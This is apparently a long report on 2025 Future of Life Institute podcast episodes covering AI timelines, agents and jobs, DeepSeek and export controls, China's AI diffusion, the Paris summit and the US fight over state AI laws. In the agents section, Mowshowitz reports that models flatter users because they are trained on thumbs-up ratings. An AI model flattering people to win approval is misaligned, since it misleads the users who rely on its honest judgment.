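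Erdil had his own doubts about the software figure. Improving threefold a year for 35 years gives a total improvement of about 5 × 10¹⁶ times. That would mean that some decades ago, developing a mind like ours would have taken more computation than all of evolution used, which he finds implausible. So software has probably only improved this quickly since about 2012, the same period in which developers have been buying far more computing power. Erdil suspects that this extra computing power drove the software progress, because researchers need it to test ideas. If he is right, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting, which is the best answer to Kokotajlo's argument from von Neumann's brain.

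Erdil also thinks people overrate research as a source of growth. Wages make up 60 to 65% of the world's income, and AI could let people use profits to make more workers, which has never been possible before. Formal research accounts for only part of productivity growth, which is itself only part of economic growth. The rest comes from more labour and capital. GATE leaves out general scientific research and still predicts enormous growth. Erdil claims only that most of the value comes from sources other than research, not that economies can do without it in the long run.

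AI companies also have an incentive to replace workers rather than do basic science. They can charge for each worker they replace, while a drug company or university may profit from a discovery an AI company makes in basic biology. Docker asked whether AI research wasn't some of the most valuable labour, and so an obvious thing to automate first. Erdil made two sizeable concessions. He agreed that it might be at first, since chips are scarce and companies will use them on the highest-paid jobs, and he accepted that AI companies keep at least some of the gains from their own software research. A company that cares most about beating its rivals may also put its chips into research even when it could earn more by selling the computing time.

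Erdil expected companies to run short of money for ever-larger training runs by about 2030. OpenAI was forecasting revenue of $100 billion a year by 2029, which he thought far too little to set off the loop in GATE. Soon after the episode, he left Epoch AI to launch Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about three decades away. His theory of broad automation is also Mechanize's business plan.

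Zvi Mowshowitz, who had published a reply to Epoch's researchers, told Docker on 9 May that they had identified some real bottlenecks, but he still thought AI research could probably speed itself up without first transforming the economy. That depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, which nobody can settle in advance by argument. He also noted how far the debate had moved. When he said he expected a slow takeoff, he meant one lasting a year rather than five minutes.

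### Agents, tests and jobs

In the same Future of Life Institute interview, Docker asked why AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, still didn't work reliably. Mowshowitz answered that even booking a flight takes dozens of small steps, and one failure can ruin the whole job. A person who gets stuck tries something else, but the agents tended to repeat the same mistake, so trying again didn't help much. For example, agents playing Pokémon got confused in the same places every time.

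He explained the growth of time horizons in similar terms. An agent that fails at 10% of steps, with independent errors, has an even chance of completing about seven steps in a row. If it fails at only 1%, it has an even chance of completing about 69. Steadily reducing the error rate therefore leads to very rapid growth in the length of tasks an agent can complete. He thought programming was special only because developers have plenty of training data and can easily check the answers, so he expected the trend to spread to other work.

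Mowshowitz also said that models flatter users because people give a thumbs-up to answers that praise them, and companies train the models on those ratings. He suggested using better raters and letting them penalize flattery very heavily. People learn not to flatter too much because getting caught once can outweigh the benefit of a dozen successful compliments, but a yes-or-no rating can't penalize a model that heavily.

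In *AI Timelines and Human Psychology (with Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse)* on 13 June, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI risk, said that benchmarks mostly contain questions with a definite answer because those are the easiest to mark. She used email as an example of how real work differs. A model writes good emails, but by the time she has explained what she and a colleague discussed last week, she could have written the email herself. It annoyed her when people applied METR's trend for software tasks to all work, but she still found the trend worrying because an AI could cause a disaster long before it could do everyone's office job.

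On 27 June, in the Future of Life Institute's *Preparing for an AI Economy (with Daniel Susskind)*, the economist Daniel Susskind told Docker that economists had wrongly assumed machines could do only routine tasks, because a programmer had to write down every rule. Then machines began to learn from data, and could make medical diagnoses without copying a doctor's reasoning. AI researchers, he said, noticed when machines replaced workers but overlooked how machines could raise demand for workers. Cash machines took over handing out money, but American banks went on to employ more tellers, who now sold financial products and gave advice.

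Susskind doubts that anyone can tell beforehand which effect will be stronger, and the same technology can have one effect at first and the other later. Satellite navigation makes human drivers more useful until cars can drive themselves, and then it makes the cars more useful instead. He added that the inventions of the 1780s took decades to show up in Britain's productivity figures. The early figures for AI look similar. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. But this can't settle the argument with Kokotajlo, who also expects the economy to look fairly ordinary until superintelligence arrives.

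### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The trend in time horizons has sped up. From one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months gives about seven hours by November 2026. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR used a newer and harder set of tasks. Starting from the same seven-month doubling time, the disputed 15% rule gives only about 11 hours. titotal was right that the curve lacked support, but a forecast of steady seven-month doubling would have been further from METR's figure.

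Kokotajlo told Docker that a slowdown in progress on tests of long programming tasks would be the best sign that he was wrong. Progress has sped up instead. He also warned that models might do brilliantly on the tests and still not replace a good programmer, and it is harder to judge whether that has happened. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits AI 2027 with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026, though he was on the team that produced it. Mowshowitz's forecast of very useful agents by the end of 2026 has come true, at least for software.

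Erdil's record is mixed so far. He said he would shorten his timelines if he saw a clear trend in agency and long-term planning, and METR has now measured one for software. He also wanted to see machines get much better at physical skills. He expected models' scores on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test from Epoch AI, to rise from about 11% to 75% by the end of 2025. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the test's hardest tier, which Epoch added after the episode. The slowdown Erdil predicted isn't due until about 2030, but Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

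The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic said in a securities filing that each engineer now contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company also used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

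Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment, as Erdil would have expected. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

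None of these figures measures the multiplier in AI 2027, because a company would have to know how fast its research would have gone without AI. The amount of code written is a poor substitute. Anthropic's engineers already produce 45 times as much code, but nobody, including Anthropic, says its research has sped up that much. AI 2027 predicted that even a superhuman coder would make research only about five times faster.

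## What did the podcast say about DeepSeek, the Paris summit and the fight over state AI laws?

Of the three, the podcast spent much time only on DeepSeek, mainly in *Inside China's AI Strategy*, an April interview with Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. The Paris summit and the proposed ban on state AI laws don't appear in any episode title from the half-year or in the Institute's chapter lists from 13 March onwards, though a guest could have mentioned either in passing. Several guests did discuss related questions, such as who should make the rules for AI and whether rival governments would follow them.

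### DeepSeek and the export controls

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model scored 79.8% on a hard American maths competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Anyone could download R1 and read its reasoning, while OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for every million tokens (word fragments) that R1 generated, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

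Headlines put the cost at under $6 million, a figure from DeepSeek's report on V3, the ordinary language model on which R1 was built. The company counted 2.788 million hours of chip time and priced each hour at $2, which gives $5.6 million. Its 2,048 Nvidia chips would have needed about 57 days to run those hours. The total excluded salaries and, as the report acknowledged, earlier research and experiments. In September 2025 the company put the cost of the extra chip time for turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

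DeepSeek therefore spent far more than $6 million in all, but the training run itself was cheap. V3 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts, only a few of which work on any one token. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of Aguirre's threshold for reporting.

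On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion in market value, because investors feared that good models would no longer need so many chips. Mowshowitz told the Future of Life Institute about a trader he had heard on a finance podcast. The trader concluded that AI could be copied and was therefore worthless, bet against the Nasdaq, and made money. Mowshowitz thought this showed how badly the market understood AI. In his view, the DeepSeek news was good for many of the companies whose shares fell, and share prices should already have reflected most of it. By July Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the fall.

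The argument about export controls was harder to settle. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, whose slower connections between chips kept it within the rules, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. The United States restricted the H800 too in October 2023. Critics of the controls said a Chinese company had nearly caught up anyway. Defenders replied that DeepSeek had used chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, and that American companies could use its more efficient methods on much bigger clusters.

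Ding gave Docker evidence for both sides. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that access to high-end chips is one of the company's biggest bottlenecks, so the controls do hurt. But Ding thinks the shortage also pushed Chinese companies towards smaller, more efficient models, which cost less to train and run. He pointed out that Alibaba's open model was already beating Meta's on many benchmarks by late summer 2024. Mowshowitz, however, told Docker that he ignored Alibaba's benchmark scores because its models kept turning out less useful than the scores implied, though he thought DeepSeek's scores could probably be trusted.

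The controls seem to limit how many models China can train and how many people it can serve, but they have not stopped it from training a good model.

### Is there an arms race?

Ding agrees that the United States and China are competing, but he thinks "arms race" is the wrong description. In the Cold War, each side could count the other's missiles and build more. He expects AI to spread through many kinds of weapons and industries, as electricity did, with no single device deciding the contest.

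Docker asked whether a country slightly ahead could suddenly pull far ahead. Ding replied that scenarios of AI rapidly improving itself make sense "in Google Docs" but that little evidence supports them. He said well-informed people in Washington more often worry about a threshold in cyberwarfare past which one country could automate its attacks and completely disable an enemy.

He answered with the example of Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The machines were not connected to outside networks, so somebody had to carry it in on a physical device. The attackers also built a replica of the site. Ding cited the scholar Rebecca Slayton, who found that writing the software made up very little of the cost once she counted the intelligence work. Even with an AI that wrote excellent code, the attackers would still have needed the spies and the replica.

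This works well for nuclear sites and less well for the rest of the economy. In 2021 criminals used a stolen password to get into Colonial Pipeline's business network, and the company shut down a major American fuel pipeline for days. Ding also said that defenders gain more than attackers when both sides put more resources into AI, citing Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. In their 2019 paper, Garfinkel and Dafoe were more cautious, arguing that extra investment can favour attackers at first and defenders only after it reaches a high enough level. Nobody has shown that investment in AI starts above that level.

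Ding was more convincing about how each government misreads the other. He described two researchers at a Chinese state institute who looked at the Biden administration's list of about 20 critical technologies, found similar lists at other American agencies, and concluded that the US government had a coordinated plan. Ding said the lists actually differ a good deal and no one coordinates them properly. American analysts make the same mistake about China. If each government believes the other has a coordinated plan, both may speed up to match programmes that don't exist.

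### Innovation without diffusion

Most of the interview was about diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. Ding distinguishes this from innovation, the first development of the technology. The difference matters most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, because nearly every business could use them. He thinks AI may be one of these technologies.

To compare countries, he sorted existing indicators into two groups. For innovation, he used measures such as the research budgets of a country's top three companies and the standing of its top three universities. For diffusion, he looked at how widely businesses use computers and cloud services, and how well companies and researchers share ideas. China ranked much higher on innovation than on diffusion, a gap he calls a diffusion deficit. He admitted to Docker that the two stages overlap and are hard to separate.

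Part of the explanation is that poorer countries adopt technologies more slowly. Ding also blames central control, and compares China, with reservations, to the Soviet Union, whose scientific successes led Western analysts to overrate its economy. He has studied training more than the other explanations. By his measures, the United States has many more universities that can produce competent AI engineers. China can therefore have world-class companies in Hangzhou and Beijing while a small factory inland gets little from their work. Chinese sources often acknowledge the problem. One report he translated criticized Chinese factories for a defect rate of 1%, when the best foreign ones managed 0.2 or 0.3%.

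Ding argued mainly from history. He attributed Britain's industrial lead to its having more ordinary workers than France who had learned applied mechanics, some of them at night classes. Inventors like James Watt often get the credit, but France produced major inventions too. Before the First World War, Germany won the Nobel Prizes in chemistry and American students went there for doctorates. The United States still came out ahead because it had trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who could introduce interchangeable parts in one industry after another.

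Docker contrasted this with the hope that an AI company might soon have the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre. Ding said that this view stops "at the genius stage", where his own account begins. He said other countries would have geniuses too, as several did when the electric generator was invented, and businesses would still need time to turn the ideas into something useful.

Docker objected that developers can send a new model to millions of customers at once, whereas electrification needed power stations and transmission lines. Ding agreed that this should speed up adoption, but noted that AI needs hardware too. He also cited OECD research finding that new technologies now reach leading companies in other countries faster than they used to, but take longer to spread from those companies to everyone else in the same country.

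Docker also objected that chatbots are becoming more general. Ding said he expects a collection of specialised services, an idea he took from the researcher Eric Drexler, and that nobody would use Google's chatbot to drive a car. When Docker asked what would happen if the same systems began writing scientific papers and planning drug development, Ding answered "maybe" and pointed to companies that build specialised products on top of general models.

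A stronger reply uses Ding's own explanation that new technologies spread slowly because skilled people are scarce. If that is right, AI differs from every earlier technology because it could supply the skill. A sufficiently capable AI could rewrite a company's old software and teach its staff, and a country short of engineers would gain the most. Adoption could still be delayed, because managers have to trust the system and regulators may have to approve it. One small example of distrust involves Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese company. Mowshowitz said Americans who tried it stopped when it asked for their credit card.

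China also looks better on some measures that Ding's indicators leave out. He called its high-speed rail, mobile payments and food delivery apps exceptions to the rule. Industrial robots would be another, since China installed more than half of the world's new ones in 2024. China may therefore be good at putting AI into factories, regardless of how much it uses cloud computing.

Ding said his views were close to those of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had just published *AI as Normal Technology*. A year later Docker interviewed the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argued at length that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology.

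### Chinese attitudes to safety

Ding found more similarity than many Americans might expect. He cited Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who found many parallels between Chinese companies' safety commitments and those made by companies at the international summits. Chinese developers read what Google, Anthropic and OpenAI publish on safety and adapt it. Ding's newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, also includes ordinary worries about privacy and jokes about failed technology, such as a camera system meant to shame jaywalkers that displayed a face from a bus advertisement.

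The vocabulary can mislead, however, because Chinese writers sometimes use their term for "value alignment" to mean that a model avoids politically sensitive content, which has little to do with controlling a superintelligence. The word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against misuse. A Chinese company could therefore promise *anquan* and alignment, and mean mainly censorship and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz was much harsher about DeepSeek, grouping it with Meta and xAI as companies that do not take the dangers "remotely seriously". Both men could be right, since Singer compared companies' promises and Mowshowitz was judging their behavior.

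### Chinese AI in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. Ding's main point about computing power still holds. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Huawei is making some progress. In December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

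China has also begun to restrict its own exports. In October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, with easier licensing for open-source work, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Ding told Docker that scenarios of runaway AI had found more of an audience in the American government than in the Chinese one. Chinese official language on risk has since moved further than he might have expected. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay isn't government policy, but Aguirre's hope for a treaty depends on the Chinese government coming to believe that AI poses a danger of this kind.

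### The Paris summit

The Paris AI Action Summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. The new name reflected a broader agenda, in which safety was one subject alongside jobs, culture and AI for the public good. Investment drew most of the attention. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion European plan. The American vice president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

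About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance had warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. FLI had wanted more from the meeting. Its president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that France had an opportunity to lead the world on cooperation, and FLI backed a new platform for mapping AI risks and possible remedies.

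The podcast's next episode, Pace's interview about gene banks, came out on 14 February, three days after the summit. The choice of topic is probably weak evidence of Docker's priorities, because he records in advance. In an interview released on 9 May, Mowshowitz speaks of the end of April as the present. With a similar delay, an interview about Paris could not have come out by 14 February.

Two months later, Docker and Duettmann discussed a subject close to the summit's in *How Will We Cooperate with AIs?*. Docker suggested that companies could develop AI in different ways under different national laws, while a single international body dealt with a few extreme dangers, such as new weapons and AI that improves itself. Duettmann distrusted such a body. She thought it would attract people who want power and keep expanding its remit, and that anyone who wanted to capture the whole system would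 know what to target. Setting it up could also be dangerous. If China or Russia saw it as an American bid for control, they would have more reason to strike first the more likely it looked to succeed.

Duettmann preferred an agreement among many parties on which capabilities nobody should develop yet. Cryptographic tools would let each company prove its compliance without handing over its models. Docker asked how a company could prove that it had no second training run hidden somewhere, and Duettmann agreed that nobody has solved this. She argued that partial checks would still build some trust. As a precedent, she cited ThinThread, a National Security Agency prototype that kept telephone data encrypted until a tripwire suggested a threat. It did well in tests, but the agency dropped it. Aguirre's plan to track chips is a better answer to Docker's question, because a hidden training run still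 needs a lot of hardware.

Mowshowitz was gloomier, asking how countries that could not agree to buy each other's goods were supposed to cooperate on AI. He did not expect governments to consider a pause until something frightening happened, but he wanted them to prepare for one now by deciding exactly what would stop and how they would monitor it. He also told Docker that "the pause letter", which FLI had published in March 2023, had damaged humanity's chances because people mocked it when the world hadn't ended six months later. Docker didn't defend the letter, and asked what preparing for a pause would involve.

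On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Chinese can use the same word for "safety" and "security", so the institute's name in Chinese did not have to change. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit.

### The ban on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing their own regulation of AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. It exempted criminal laws, and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. The ban would have covered a special liability rule for AI companies, so no state could have tried Aguirre's liability proposal.

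Supporters of the ban said that state legislators had introduced about a thousand AI bills, and that a small company could not comply with fifty sets of rules. They also thought differing state laws would slow American companies in the race with China. Opponents, who included FLI, 40 state attorneys general and some Republican governors, answered that Congress had no national rules to replace the state ones. The difficulty of complying with fifty sets of rules is a reasonable argument for a federal law to replace them, but the House offered only the ban.

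Ten years was also a very long time compared with the guests' forecasts for AI. The ban would have lasted until 2035, well past the date when Kokotajlo expected AI to take over its own development.

House Republicans published the clause on 11 May, after the Ding and Mowshowitz episodes, so neither guest could have discussed it. But two of Ding's remarks are relevant to the dispute. He said that, by some accounts, China's registry of algorithms drew on an initiative by the New York state government, which suggests that a state can influence policy far beyond its borders. He also doubted that safety rules always slow a technology down, and wanted historians to study cases such as the exploding steamboats of the nineteenth century. If passengers avoid a dangerous machine, a rule that makes it safer can help it spread. But the main American law regulating steamboat boilers, passed in 1852, was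 federal, so the example doesn't support the case for state laws in particular.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn to shorten it to five years. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis against. Trump signed the bill without the ban on 4 July.

The White House continued its effort against state AI laws in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so much depends on judges and Congress. The states have remained active. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of presenting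 ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

The federal government has meanwhile taken more control of AI, partly through the export controls it uses against China. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used these controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Opponents of the 2025 ban had complained that there was no federal regulation to replace state laws. Some federal regulation now exists, but it depends largely on the administration's discretion.

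The 7 May 2026 episode had a separate chapter on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Docker discussed it for about six minutes with Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, Bullock's broader subject was how governments can prepare for very advanced AI without locking in premature rules. He favours measures that leave later choices open, such as transparency, reporting and hiring more technical staff. A ten-year ban on state regulation would have ruled out many of those choices.
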